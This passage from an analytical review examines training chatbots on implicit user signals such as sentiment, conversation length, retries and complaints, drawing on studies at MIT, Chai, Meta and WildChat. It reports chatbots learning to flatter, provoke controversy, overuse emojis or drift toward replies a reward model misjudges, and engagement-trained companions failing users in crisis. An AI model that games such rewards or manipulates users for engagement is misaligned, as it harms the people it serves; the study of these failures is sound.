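| No penalty, lowest of five estimates | 1.53 ± 0.24 | 1.60 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| No penalty | 1.30 ± 0.19 | 1.15 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

The chatbot with the softened maximum, which blends the estimates for the possible next words instead of taking the highest, got by far the best reactions. Yet people rated its quality 0.67 points below the baseline's. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the 95% interval for that gap is about 0.03 to 1.3, so the gap is probably real. Jaques and colleagues suspect that their small log led the chatbots to keep repeating a few kinds of message that people had reacted well to, and the diversity ratings fit this explanation.

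Votes rank the six chatbots in the same order as the quality ratings, except that the bottom two are swapped, while human reward ranks the baseline fourth. The agreement between votes and ratings isn't surprising, since both are deliberate judgements by the same people. But it suggests that even if votes are too rare to train on, they are a better way to check the trained chatbot than the reactions it was trained to produce.

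The researchers also trained eight chatbots with the penalty on one reward each.

| Reward | Quality | Sum of five ratings | Votes | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 2.60 ± 0.49 | 14.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Word overlap with the user's message | 2.58 ± 0.52 | 14.60 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Manual votes | 2.53 ± 0.51 | 14.53 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| User's laughter | 2.53 ± 0.47 | 14.28 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
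| Avoiding repetition | 2.48 ± 0.45 | 15.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Asking questions | 2.43 ± 0.52 | 14.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Similar meaning to the user's message | 2.05 ± 0.41 | 12.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Chatbot's own sentiment | 1.90 ± 0.45 | 12.05 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

None of these chatbots beat the baseline's 2.65 for quality or its 16.03 for the sum. Of the eight chatbots, the one rewarded for its own cheerfulness got the most positive reactions and the lowest quality rating. The most likely explanation is that people respond to friendliness in kind, even when they think the conversation is poor. The researchers gave no confidence intervals for human reward, so the order in that column may be partly due to chance.

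Positive user sentiment can be a reasonable sign of quality when no model is being trained on it. In *Sentiment Matters* (Guo, Burke and Griggs, 2025), 50 people talked to simulated assistants for self-driving cars, and how positive they found the replies best predicted their ratings of the service. The MIT group had earlier combined sentiment with other measures of a conversation in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019), and the combination had a correlation above 0.7 with people's quality ratings of different chatbots. Those chatbots had not been trained to maximise the measures. When the group later trained chatbots on a similar mixture with different weights, people's reactions improved but quality did not.

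### Whether sentiment beats votes

Jaques and colleagues concluded in both papers that implicit signals work better than manual votes. Their main argument is that users rarely voted, even though the researchers had asked them to, whereas every message a user writes has a sentiment score.

This argument is good but incomplete. As a rough rule, the evidence in a set of labels grows with the number of labels times the square of their correlation with what the developer wants. Suppose users vote on 2% of 45,000 replies, every reply gets a sentiment score, and the correlation with helpfulness is 0.6 for votes and 0.2 for sentiment. The 900 votes give 900 × 0.36 = 324 units of evidence, while the sentiment scores give 45,000 × 0.04 = 1,800, so sentiment provides more evidence despite its weaker correlation.

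The results from the trained chatbots give this calculation some support. In 2019, the chatbot trained on user sentiment got more positive messages from new users. The chatbot trained on votes in 2020 did not get more votes than the others, as would be expected if it had too few examples to learn from. Scarce votes cause reward model error, which sentiment largely avoids. But the calculation treats everything else in the sentiment score as random noise. If part of it is politeness, which a chatbot can learn to elicit, more messages will not average it away.

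The ratings are inconclusive. In 2020 the sentiment-trained chatbot scored 0.07 points higher for quality than the vote-trained one, with a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.78. The vote-trained chatbot scored slightly higher on the sum of the five ratings. If the true gap in quality were 0.07, each chatbot would need roughly 4,000 ratings instead of 40 to reduce the margin of error to that size.

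The 2019 results are more favourable to sentiment. The sentiment-trained chatbot had a quality score of 2.47, against 2.14 for the vote-trained one, a gap that could still be chance. Its sum of ratings was 15.40 against 13.00, a difference just outside the margin of error, but this is one of many possible comparisons among eight chatbots, so such a marginal result calls for some caution. The 2019 and 2020 results may also both be right. If the vote-trained chatbot did worse in 2019 because votes were scarce, a log three times the size should have helped it most, and it did catch up in 2020. But the underlying language model also changed between the two experiments, so this explanation is only a guess.

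### What else a sentiment score measures

A user's mood and the subject of the conversation affect the user's tone, whatever the chatbot says. Rewarding improvement in mood rather than its level could correct for this. Jaques and colleagues tried this in 2019 by rewarding conversations in which the user's happiest message came after their unhappiest one, but the resulting chatbot scored 2.02 for quality, compared with 2.47 for the one trained on plain sentiment.

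Many messages have no emotional tone at all, which weakens the density argument. *WildReward* (2026), a project that trains reward models on users' follow-up messages, counts requests such as "Okay, next question." as neutral or unclear. In those cases, its labeling instructions allow the labeler to judge the quality of the chatbot's reply directly, so the label is no longer a signal from the user.

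Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a sentiment score, as when a user writes "great job" after the third wrong answer. In *Sarc7* (2025), Claude 3.5, now an old model, identified only 10% of politely sarcastic texts with one prompt and 33% with another, while human agreement was 57%. The model probably mistook some of these texts for other types of sarcasm, which would matter less for a reward. Discarding uncertain labels may not help much. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) found that a sentiment classifier trained on Twitter posts was nearly as confident on sarcastic tweets as on others, with average confidence of 0.74 and 0.77.

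Politeness also varies between people and cultures. Some users thank a chatbot for everything and others never do, so a chatbot trained on one group's manners could misinterpret another's. The MIT conversations and ratings came from online workers in the United States, and Jaques and colleagues say that developers should collect more diverse data before using the method in real products.

Classifiers make many mistakes even on text that people write to express an opinion. The classifier tested in *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) agreed with human coders on 75% of 279 app-store reviews of AI chatbots. It rarely confused praise with criticism, but it labeled 89 reviews neutral, while the coders labeled only 41 neutral. Developers sometimes use even simpler methods, such as the reward described in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which is based partly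 on sentiment keywords in the user's next message.

Even a perfect reading of tone would miss much of what users think. In interviews described in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people's ratings of chatbots correlated only weakly with the sentiment of what they said about them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could detect dissatisfaction in 107 real ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that follow a dissatisfying reply, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. About 17.8% of the users' next messages followed such a reply, so random guessing would score the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, given only the user's next message, scored about 26%, and a small model trained for the task scored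 33%.

Giving GPT-5.1 the chatbot's reply as well lowered its score to about 20%, apparently in part because it mistook changes of subject for dissatisfaction. One dissatisfied user wrote only "SHORTER", a clear complaint with no obvious emotion. These scores look far worse than those of Hancock and colleagues, but the two studies used different measures, and Hancock and colleagues left out borderline ratings. The chatbots of 2019 often replied with nonsense, and users told them so. Modern chatbots make subtler mistakes, which users' tone may be less likely to reveal.

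## Rewarding longer conversations on the Chai app

Chai tried conversation length as a reward on an app with millions of users, whereas the MIT group tried it on one small chatbot. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep talking, used them to choose what the app's characters said, and compared the results in live tests. Their paper is the fullest public account of a reward model built on conversation length. They also found that the reward that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back, which counts against the method.

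### Which replies count as good

Irvine and colleagues measured mean conversation length by counting user messages. They excluded conversations of more than 100 messages because a few very long ones made the average unstable. This exclusion can lower the score of a more engaging chatbot. Suppose two conversations last 10 and 90 messages, for an average of 50. If a more engaging chatbot extends the second to 110 messages, that conversation is excluded and the average falls to 10.

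A reward model needs a label for each reply, not for each conversation. In a conversation with N replies, reply number i is

good if N − i ≥ K, and bad if N − i < K

Here N − i is the number of messages the user sent after that reply, and K is a cut-off that the researchers choose. The last K replies count as bad and the earlier ones as good. With K = 1, only the reply just before the user left counts as bad.

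The rule doesn't account for why the conversation ended. If a mentor character drafts a good apology for the user to send to a friend, and the user leaves to send it, the rule labels that reply as bad for any value of K. It also labels a dull reply as good if it comes near the start of a long conversation.

The conversation history only partly corrects for this. If a user writes that it is late and they need to sleep, the reward model can learn that they will probably leave no matter what the character says. But best-of-N selection depends on differences in score between drafts. A draft that wishes the user good night will probably score below one that starts a new story, because the new story is more likely to get a reply.

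A small increase in the chance that a user answers each reply can make conversations noticeably longer. Chai Research, the company behind the app, wrote in a blog post about the same system that a conversation has roughly 11 replies. If every reply had the same chance of ending the conversation, an average of 11 replies would imply a chance of 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Reducing it to 7.4% would make conversations 23.6% longer, the gain Chai measured in its main test. That reduction requires only about one more user in 60 to answer each reply.

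### The data and the live tests

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which an outside developer had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Irvine and colleagues found that training on ordinary dialogue made the model bland. Their dataset contains 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. It records how many more messages the user sent after that reply, whether they pressed the retry button, and any star rating they gave.

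Chai had plenty of these signals. By the company's count, the app served over 70 million replies a day, and users retried about 20% of them and rated about 1%. That comes to about 14 million retries and 700,000 ratings a day, along with about 6 million conversation endings.

The reward models were mostly versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The app used best-of-N selection with four drafts per reply. The researchers first compared conversation length with and without the reward model for about twelve hours. If a reward model led to longer conversations than the previous best, they ran a second test that followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

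Predictions improved with more data. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5. With 24 million examples, the smallest GPT-2 model lengthened conversations by about 50%, though 14 points of that came from changing its input to include more of the conversation. The method also lengthened conversations with a second version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned.

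These gains reflect falling reward model error, not falling signal error.

### Longer conversations, fewer returning users

For the main test, Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models. The first predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would not press the retry button, and the third whether both would be true. The table shows the changes over thirty days compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

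| Reward for | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| Not pressing retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

All the changes are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% gain means 13% were active with one.

Chai Research calls retention its "north star" and conversation length an approximation to it. Every reward model improved both, but the reward for continuing, which had the largest effect on length, had the smallest on retention. The retry reward barely changed length but improved retention twice as much as the reward for continuing did. Chai usually tested retention only when a reward model had set a new record for length. If the team had followed that procedure strictly here and tested the reward for continuing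 first, it would have rejected the two reward models that improved retention more.

The margins of error are fairly wide. If they are standard errors and the groups are independent, the retry reward leads the reward for continuing by about two standard errors, so the difference is probably real. The combined reward leads the retry reward by less than one standard error, which could easily be chance. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that length is a poor guide to retention, but only weak evidence that adding length to the retry reward helps.

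It isn't clear why the retry reward kept more users. All three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount, so fewer retries can't explain it. The retry label may be less noisy, because a user whose train arrives stops talking but does not press retry. A retry is therefore better evidence of what the user thought of the reply. Alternatively, the reward for continuing may have favoured replies that prolonged a conversation without making the user want another. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such replies would be more moreish but no more valuable.

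Choosing between these explanations would require reading the selected replies, and Irvine and colleagues reported no analysis of what those replies said. They also did not measure accuracy or users' wellbeing. Logs from other chatbots suggest what a length reward might pick up. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The rest of a conversation tended to last more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after one in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. Romance may not cause the extra length, since devoted users may both have longer conversations and exchange more romantic messages. But a reward model learns correlations, so it could score romantic drafts highly in either case.

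The paper is also clearly a draft. The letter X stands in for several missing numbers, including the gain from raising K from 1 to 2, and a note about adding a hypothesis is still in the text. The printed labelling formula puts one reply in both the good and the bad group, although the explanation around it makes the intended rule clear. The abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in any of the tables is 51%. The main results are complete, and the company's blog post also reports that the combined reward improved retention by over 30%. Irvine and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can retrain the reward models, but only Chai can repeat the live tests.

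### What else changes conversation length

Irvine and colleagues deliberately slowed the app down and found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3.0% and two seconds shortened them by 6.1%, although the delay did not change the content of the replies. Conversation length therefore measures the whole experience of using the app, including its speed. Pricing also affected conversation length, because users who did not pay could send at most 70 messages a day and many conversations stopped at that limit.

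Delay also limits best-of-N selection. Raising the number of drafts from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it quadrupled the computation needed to write them. If each second of delay still shortened conversations by 3%, about four and a half seconds of extra waiting would cancel the gain. The researchers settled on four drafts as a compromise.

Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Surprisingly, one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, so it may have had no effect. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones,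 which fits Hancock and colleagues' finding that annoyance is easier to detect than delight. The result could also mean that the replies people rate most highly aren't the ones that keep them talking, in which case conversation length would not fully measure what users value.

The gains were also smaller in the longer test. In the short tests, with 12 million training examples, the reward for continuing lengthened conversations by 51% and the retry reward by 21%. Over thirty days, the gains were 24% and 4%. Irvine and colleagues warn against comparing tests from different periods, and the short tests included existing users while the long one followed new users. But the drop could also be partly due to novelty wearing off, which a twelve-hour test could not detect.

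### Is engagement the right goal for an entertainment app?

Irvine and colleagues argue that social chatbots are inherently meant to engage and entertain, so how long people spend with one and whether they return are direct evidence of its quality. Chai Research adds that people use the app for storytelling and role-play, and that annotators find it harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is accurate or helpful.

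This is a good argument for treating Chai differently from Bing. A pirate adventure often has no correct answer, and continuing the conversation is much closer to what the user wants than it is in a work tool.

In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, a podcast interview from early 2025, Chai's founder and chief executive, William Beauchamp, also argues that "you can't cheat consumers", because a bored user can easily switch to a rival such as Character.AI. He says a typical Chai session lasts 90 minutes, compared with 70 on TikTok. He believes people feel they have wasted their time after scrolling through videos, but feel they have taken part in something after talking to a chatbot. He also mentions users with depression or eating disorders who say the app helps them.

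Users can easily switch apps, so opening Chai shows that they prefer it to the alternatives at that moment. But if the rivals also train for engagement, switching won't necessarily bring users closer to what they would want on reflection. Beauchamp himself gives an example of an easily inflated rating. He says he could make any language model 20% funnier just by training it to swear, and asks whether such gains are real improvements in quality or only superficial.

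The entertainment argument also covers only part of what people do on Chai. In the same interview, Beauchamp recalls that his early chatbots for news and recipes attracted almost nobody. The first success was a therapist character written by his sister, which about 20 people used for an average of 20 minutes each. He took this as a sign of what people wanted. These numbers were good evidence of demand, but they don't show whether the users felt better afterward, which is usually what people want from talking to a therapist.

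The difference matters most when a user is in danger. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found in 2026 that Chai and two other companion apps, Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to mental health or crisis support for self-harm. Chai has since restricted free access to its companions and requires a subscription. The finding does not show that rewarding engagement caused this failure, but such a reward does not encourage a chatbot to refer users to support. If a character recommends a helpline and the user stops chatting to call it, Chai's labelling rule marks the recommendation as bad.

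Evidence about the effects of companion chatbots is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), however, only 22% of the people assigned to talk to a chatbot continued after the study ended, compared with 62% of those assigned to play word games. Neither study tested the effect of training a chatbot for engagement.

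It seems reasonable for an entertainment app to measure engagement, but unsafe for it to maximise engagement alone. Retention is the better of Chai's two measures, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model would suggest.

### What Chai did next

Chai continued to train for engagement with larger models and stronger methods. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had one of several chatbots, chosen at random, write each reply in a conversation. Together, three models with 6 or 13 billion parameters matched or beat the much larger ChatGPT on the app's own measures in thirty-day tests. Beauchamp's explanation is that one model may be clever and another funny, so a user who gets replies from both has a clever and funny conversation.

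By early 2025, Chai was choosing among 16 drafts for each reply. Beauchamp said that a reward model could start by learning from 50 million messages to predict whether a user would respond. But Chai now tested new chatbots with user ratings instead of waiting thirty days to measure retention. It showed each chatbot to 5,000 users, who rated it, and had a result in about three hours. This let a small team test at least 100 models a week.

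The change replaced an implicit signal with explicit feedback, at least for evaluation. The MIT results give some support for the change, since votes matched people's considered ratings better than their reactions did. However, a quick rating measures someone's immediate impression of a reply, so swearing can probably raise it more easily than it can raise thirty-day retention.

Chai has said little about the habits its chatbots picked up. According to a published summary, MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a 2025 podcast episode that Chai sponsored, discusses how a chatbot trained to maximise engagement starts to end every message with a question. This account is second-hand, but one would expect the labelling rule to produce this habit, because a question invites the user to send another message.

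In 2023, Chai used only best-of-N selection. It has since turned to reinforcement learning, which optimizes the reward harder, so a flawed reward can do much more damage. *AI Post Training*, a 2026 announcement from Chai Research, reports that results kept improving when the company used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. The base model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, over 250 times as many as GPT-J. The same page describes the company's work on models trained with human feedback as "optimizing for user retention".

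### Meta's AI characters

Character.AI and Replika, two of the best-known companion apps, have published little about how they train their chatbots. Meta has published much more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to raise two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is roughly how regularly people used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at all, so it can rise simply because occasional users leave.

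Meta tested eight versions after the public launch in July 2024, each in a seven-day A/B test. Seven improved engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The goal was user engagement, but most of the training signal came from paid annotators. They compared replies and chose the more engaging one, and the main reward model was trained on their choices.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, which is Chai's rule with K = 1 and a time limit. When the researchers compared whole versions of the chatbot, this model and another that predicted thumbs-up reactions mostly agreed with the main reward model. They still judged such models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

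- Users often gave a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible. The model therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries were common, so the model learned to favour those too.
- Positive reactions were more common in some kinds of conversation than others, for example romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict them by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
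- The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Training on thumbs-up ratings creates almost the reverse of Chai's problem. A friendly goodbye tends to earn a thumbs-up, but it gets a bad label under a length rule because the user then leaves. A reply's label can therefore change with the signal the developer picked, and neither signal measures whether the user got what they came for.

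Version 12 went wrong even though its reward was based mostly on annotators' judgements. A reward model trained on conversations with real users scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50% to 65% that was normal for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot also used far more emojis. Meta wanted engagement and didn't get it, so this was reward model error. The chatbot had moved towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

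Not all of the chatbot's bad habits came from the reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

After version 12, Nie and colleagues used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select example replies for the chatbot to imitate. They tracked refusals, formatting, tone and how well the characters followed instructions, and several of these improved along with engagement. These checks can detect a chatbot that lectures people or overuses emojis, but they don't measure whether people were glad they had spent time with it.

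## Labels read from the user's next message, from BlenderBot to work assistants

Chai measured how its reward models changed users' behaviour but not how they changed the characters' replies. In a 2024 study, Pang and colleagues looked at replies. They compared several signals using the same chatbot and log, so differences between the results come mainly from the choice of signal.

### Six labels on one chatbot

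The log came from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. It held 3.1 million chatbot messages and as many user messages, dating from August 2022 to January 2023. The researchers labeled each chatbot message by what the user did next. They tried six definitions of a good message:

- **Replied:** the user wrote back at all. This is Chai's rule with K = 1.
- **Length 20:** the user's next message had at least 20 words.
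- **Length 5:** it had at least five words.
- **Non-negative sentiment:** it had at least five words and a positive or neutral tone.
- **Positive sentiment:** it had at least five words and a positive tone.
- **Joy:** it had at least five words, and an emotion classifier labeled it as joy rather than one of six other categories, such as anger or surprise.

For each definition, the researchers trained a classifier with about 355 million parameters to predict the label from the conversation so far and the chatbot's message. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies and the classifier chose one, which is stronger selection than Chai's best of four.

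Pang and colleagues also tried a label based on how many more messages the user sent, with cut-offs from two to ten. The best classifier predicted it correctly only 58.7% of the time, so they dropped the label. What a user does several messages later depends on many things besides the current reply.

Crowdworkers compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's ordinary reply to the same conversation. Their instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, and a majority vote of five workers decided each comparison. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to check the replies for specific behaviours, and its answers matched theirs more than 90% of the time. They relied on people to compare replies because GPT-3.5's judgments of which of two replies was better matched theirs only 64.5% of the time.

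In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Label | Classifier accuracy | Lead | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable of 20 replies | – | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Replied | 67.8% | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
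| Length 20 | 76.1% | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Length 5 | 62.4% | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Non-negative sentiment | 60.3% | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive sentiment | 67.0% | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy | 67.5% | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads for length 20 and joy were statistically significant at the 5% level. Even these may be slightly too high, because the researchers collected a second hundred comparisons only for labels that had looked promising in the first hundred.

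Selecting replies that users would probably answer did not improve quality as judged by crowdworkers. A similar reward at Chai lengthened conversations and kept more users, but this is compatible with the crowdworkers' result because Chai measured user behavior rather than the quality of replies. The "replied" classifier also found little difference between candidates. It gave BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, so nearly all of them were already rated as likely to get an answer.

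Length 20 had the largest lead but also tied for the most unfriendly replies. It could still lead because only 25 of the 200 replies checked were unfriendly, and the rest could win comparisons. When Pang and colleagues left out replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, length 20's lead rose from 12 points to about 16, and joy's rose from 9.5 to about 17. A developer who looked only at the overall lead would have chosen length 20 and missed the unfriendliness.

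Information-seeking replies, such as questions, became more common under every label. Some of this increase did not come from user responses, because picking the most probable of the 20 replies was enough to raise the share from 32.5% to 43%. Off-topic questions rose from 3% of replies to 8% under the length 5, non-negative sentiment and joy labels.

### Does provocation prolong a conversation?

Pang and colleagues suggest that the "replied" label favoured controversial messages because they provoke people into answering again. Similarly, an unfriendly message may annoy someone into writing a long response. A reward model can learn to favour provocative messages from a log in which people answered them more often than bland ones, even if it has no concept of provocation.

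If this explanation is right, the problem is signal error, as with Bing's extra queries. The reward model correctly predicts that the user will write back, but the user is writing back to object.

However, nobody chatted with the modified versions of BlenderBot, so the study can't show that provocative replies kept people talking. Heated conversations may contain both more controversial messages and more persistent users. In that case, the reward model would be in error, favouring controversy that didn't cause any extra replies. A live test could distinguish between these explanations.

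The size of the effect is also uncertain. Controversial replies rose from 34 in 200 to 49 in 200 under the "replied" label. If the samples are independent, that is a rise of about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, could easily be chance. The difference between labels is much clearer, with 49 controversial replies under the "replied" label and 17 under the joy label, a gap of more than four standard errors. The choice of signal therefore clearly changed the chatbot's behaviour, but it is less certain that rewarding replies made BlenderBot worse.

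Using the joy label halved the share of controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or everyday misfortune. If a user says that their father has just died, no reply is likely to bring joy, but changing the subject to holidays may have a better chance than asking about him. The researchers didn't measure how often the chatbot avoided serious subjects. The crowdworkers may also have missed the problem, since their instructions called for friendly replies and didn't mention taking the user's situation seriously.

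### Why a complaint says more than praise or silence

People who use an assistant for work often need to correct it, so they may say directly what was wrong in their next message. Several studies have looked for such messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

*WildReward* sorted 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 17% were negative about the previous reply, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear judgement. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also counted users who refined their request, and found that 26.5% of all user messages were new attempts with feedback and 1.25% were praise. On either count, criticism is about 20 times as common as praise.

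Users probably complain more often than they give praise because a complaint can get them a better answer. Complaints also tend to be more specific. "Great" applies to the whole reply, but "the y-axis has no label" identifies one fault and implies the correction.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this detail helps. They took good answers to difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and programming, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. For example, it might remove the condition from a database command so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to improve the answers, with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

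| Feedback given | Qwen3-8B (small) | Gemini 3 Flash (large) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| The answer is wrong | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| What the problem is | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

A thumbs-down or a negative sentiment label shows only that something is wrong. For both models, knowing only this gave roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction, so turning complaints into good-or-bad labels discards most of their value. However, the experiment is biased in favour of complaints, because the model that planted the error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was nearly always right. Real users sometimes insist that a correct answer is wrong, and a chatbot trained to satisfy them would learn to abandon correct answers.

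Messages without clear feedback are much harder to interpret. About 86% of those inspected in *WildReward* were new requests unrelated to the previous reply, and the user may have got what they needed or given up. One sensible response is to learn almost nothing from such messages. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does this without a special rule, by comparing the chatbot's word probabilities before and after it reads the user's next message. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the probabilities barely changed, so the message had almost no effect on training.

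Praise can also be misleading, and it doesn't always mean the same thing on different sites. Liu and colleagues studied logs from WildChat and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing. Some Arena visitors used praise to encourage a model that had begun to break its safety rules. But in WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written, so some of that praise was probably for good answers to demanding questions.

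### When training on complaints helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints can improve a model. They collected replies that users had complained about and had GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, write two sets of new replies, one using the original reply and the complaint, the other using only the original request. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 examples from each set.

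The table gives the results for WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies labeled good or bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
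| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Revising replies in light of the user's complaint worked best on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did much worse than writing new replies. Much of the improvement in the table came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback.

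A complaint often adds information that was missing from the request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training a model to answer the original request with the vegan recipe teaches it to add a restriction that most people asking for pasta don't have. Guessing at unstated preferences may help with short, vague questions but hurt when the user has already given detailed instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the WildBench results, though they did not test it. The problem could be common, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify real complaints and found that only 47.9% were rated as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

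Poor detection is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to find feedback in the logs. On conversations they had labeled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The training data must therefore have included many messages wrongly labeled as complaints.

### Can an AI judge recognise a good correction?

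Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that part of the disappointing result comes from how researchers evaluate feedback. In an earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues, a reward model rated the reply revised using the complaint higher than the new reply only 48% of the time, and 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on 1,000 real complaints. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. A stronger Gemini model was then asked which version was better in the cases where only the one written with the complaint had resolved the issue. It chose that version in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. It could also call a tie, so not all the other verdicts favoured the version written without the complaint.

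The researchers suggest a model that can't find an error on its own will often fail to notice that another model has fixed it. If so, a developer who relies on an AI judge could discard the very feedback that adds something models don't already know. The judge also seemed to be swayed by improvements in style.

The evidence is stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. An AI model decided whether each issue had been resolved, and human annotators checked a sample of its decisions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The study tested only revisions, not training. GPT-4 assigned the WildBench scores, and its judgments may partly explain why they were low, but the pasta problem would remain even with a perfect judge.

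### Better results after heavy filtering

Jin and colleagues at Meta, including the BlenderBot researcher Jason Weston, got better results from the same source of complaints. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, revise replies in light of users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the revisions to the originals. They also gave it a summary of each user's tastes, based on that user's other conversations. This may reduce the pasta problem, because the model can learn to give vegan recipes to users whose history suggests they want them.

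An AI judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking the user's apparent tastes into account. Training raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 54.9%. A version trained on replies written without the complaints reached 47.3%, so the complaints account for about a third of the gain. In a separate test, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time.

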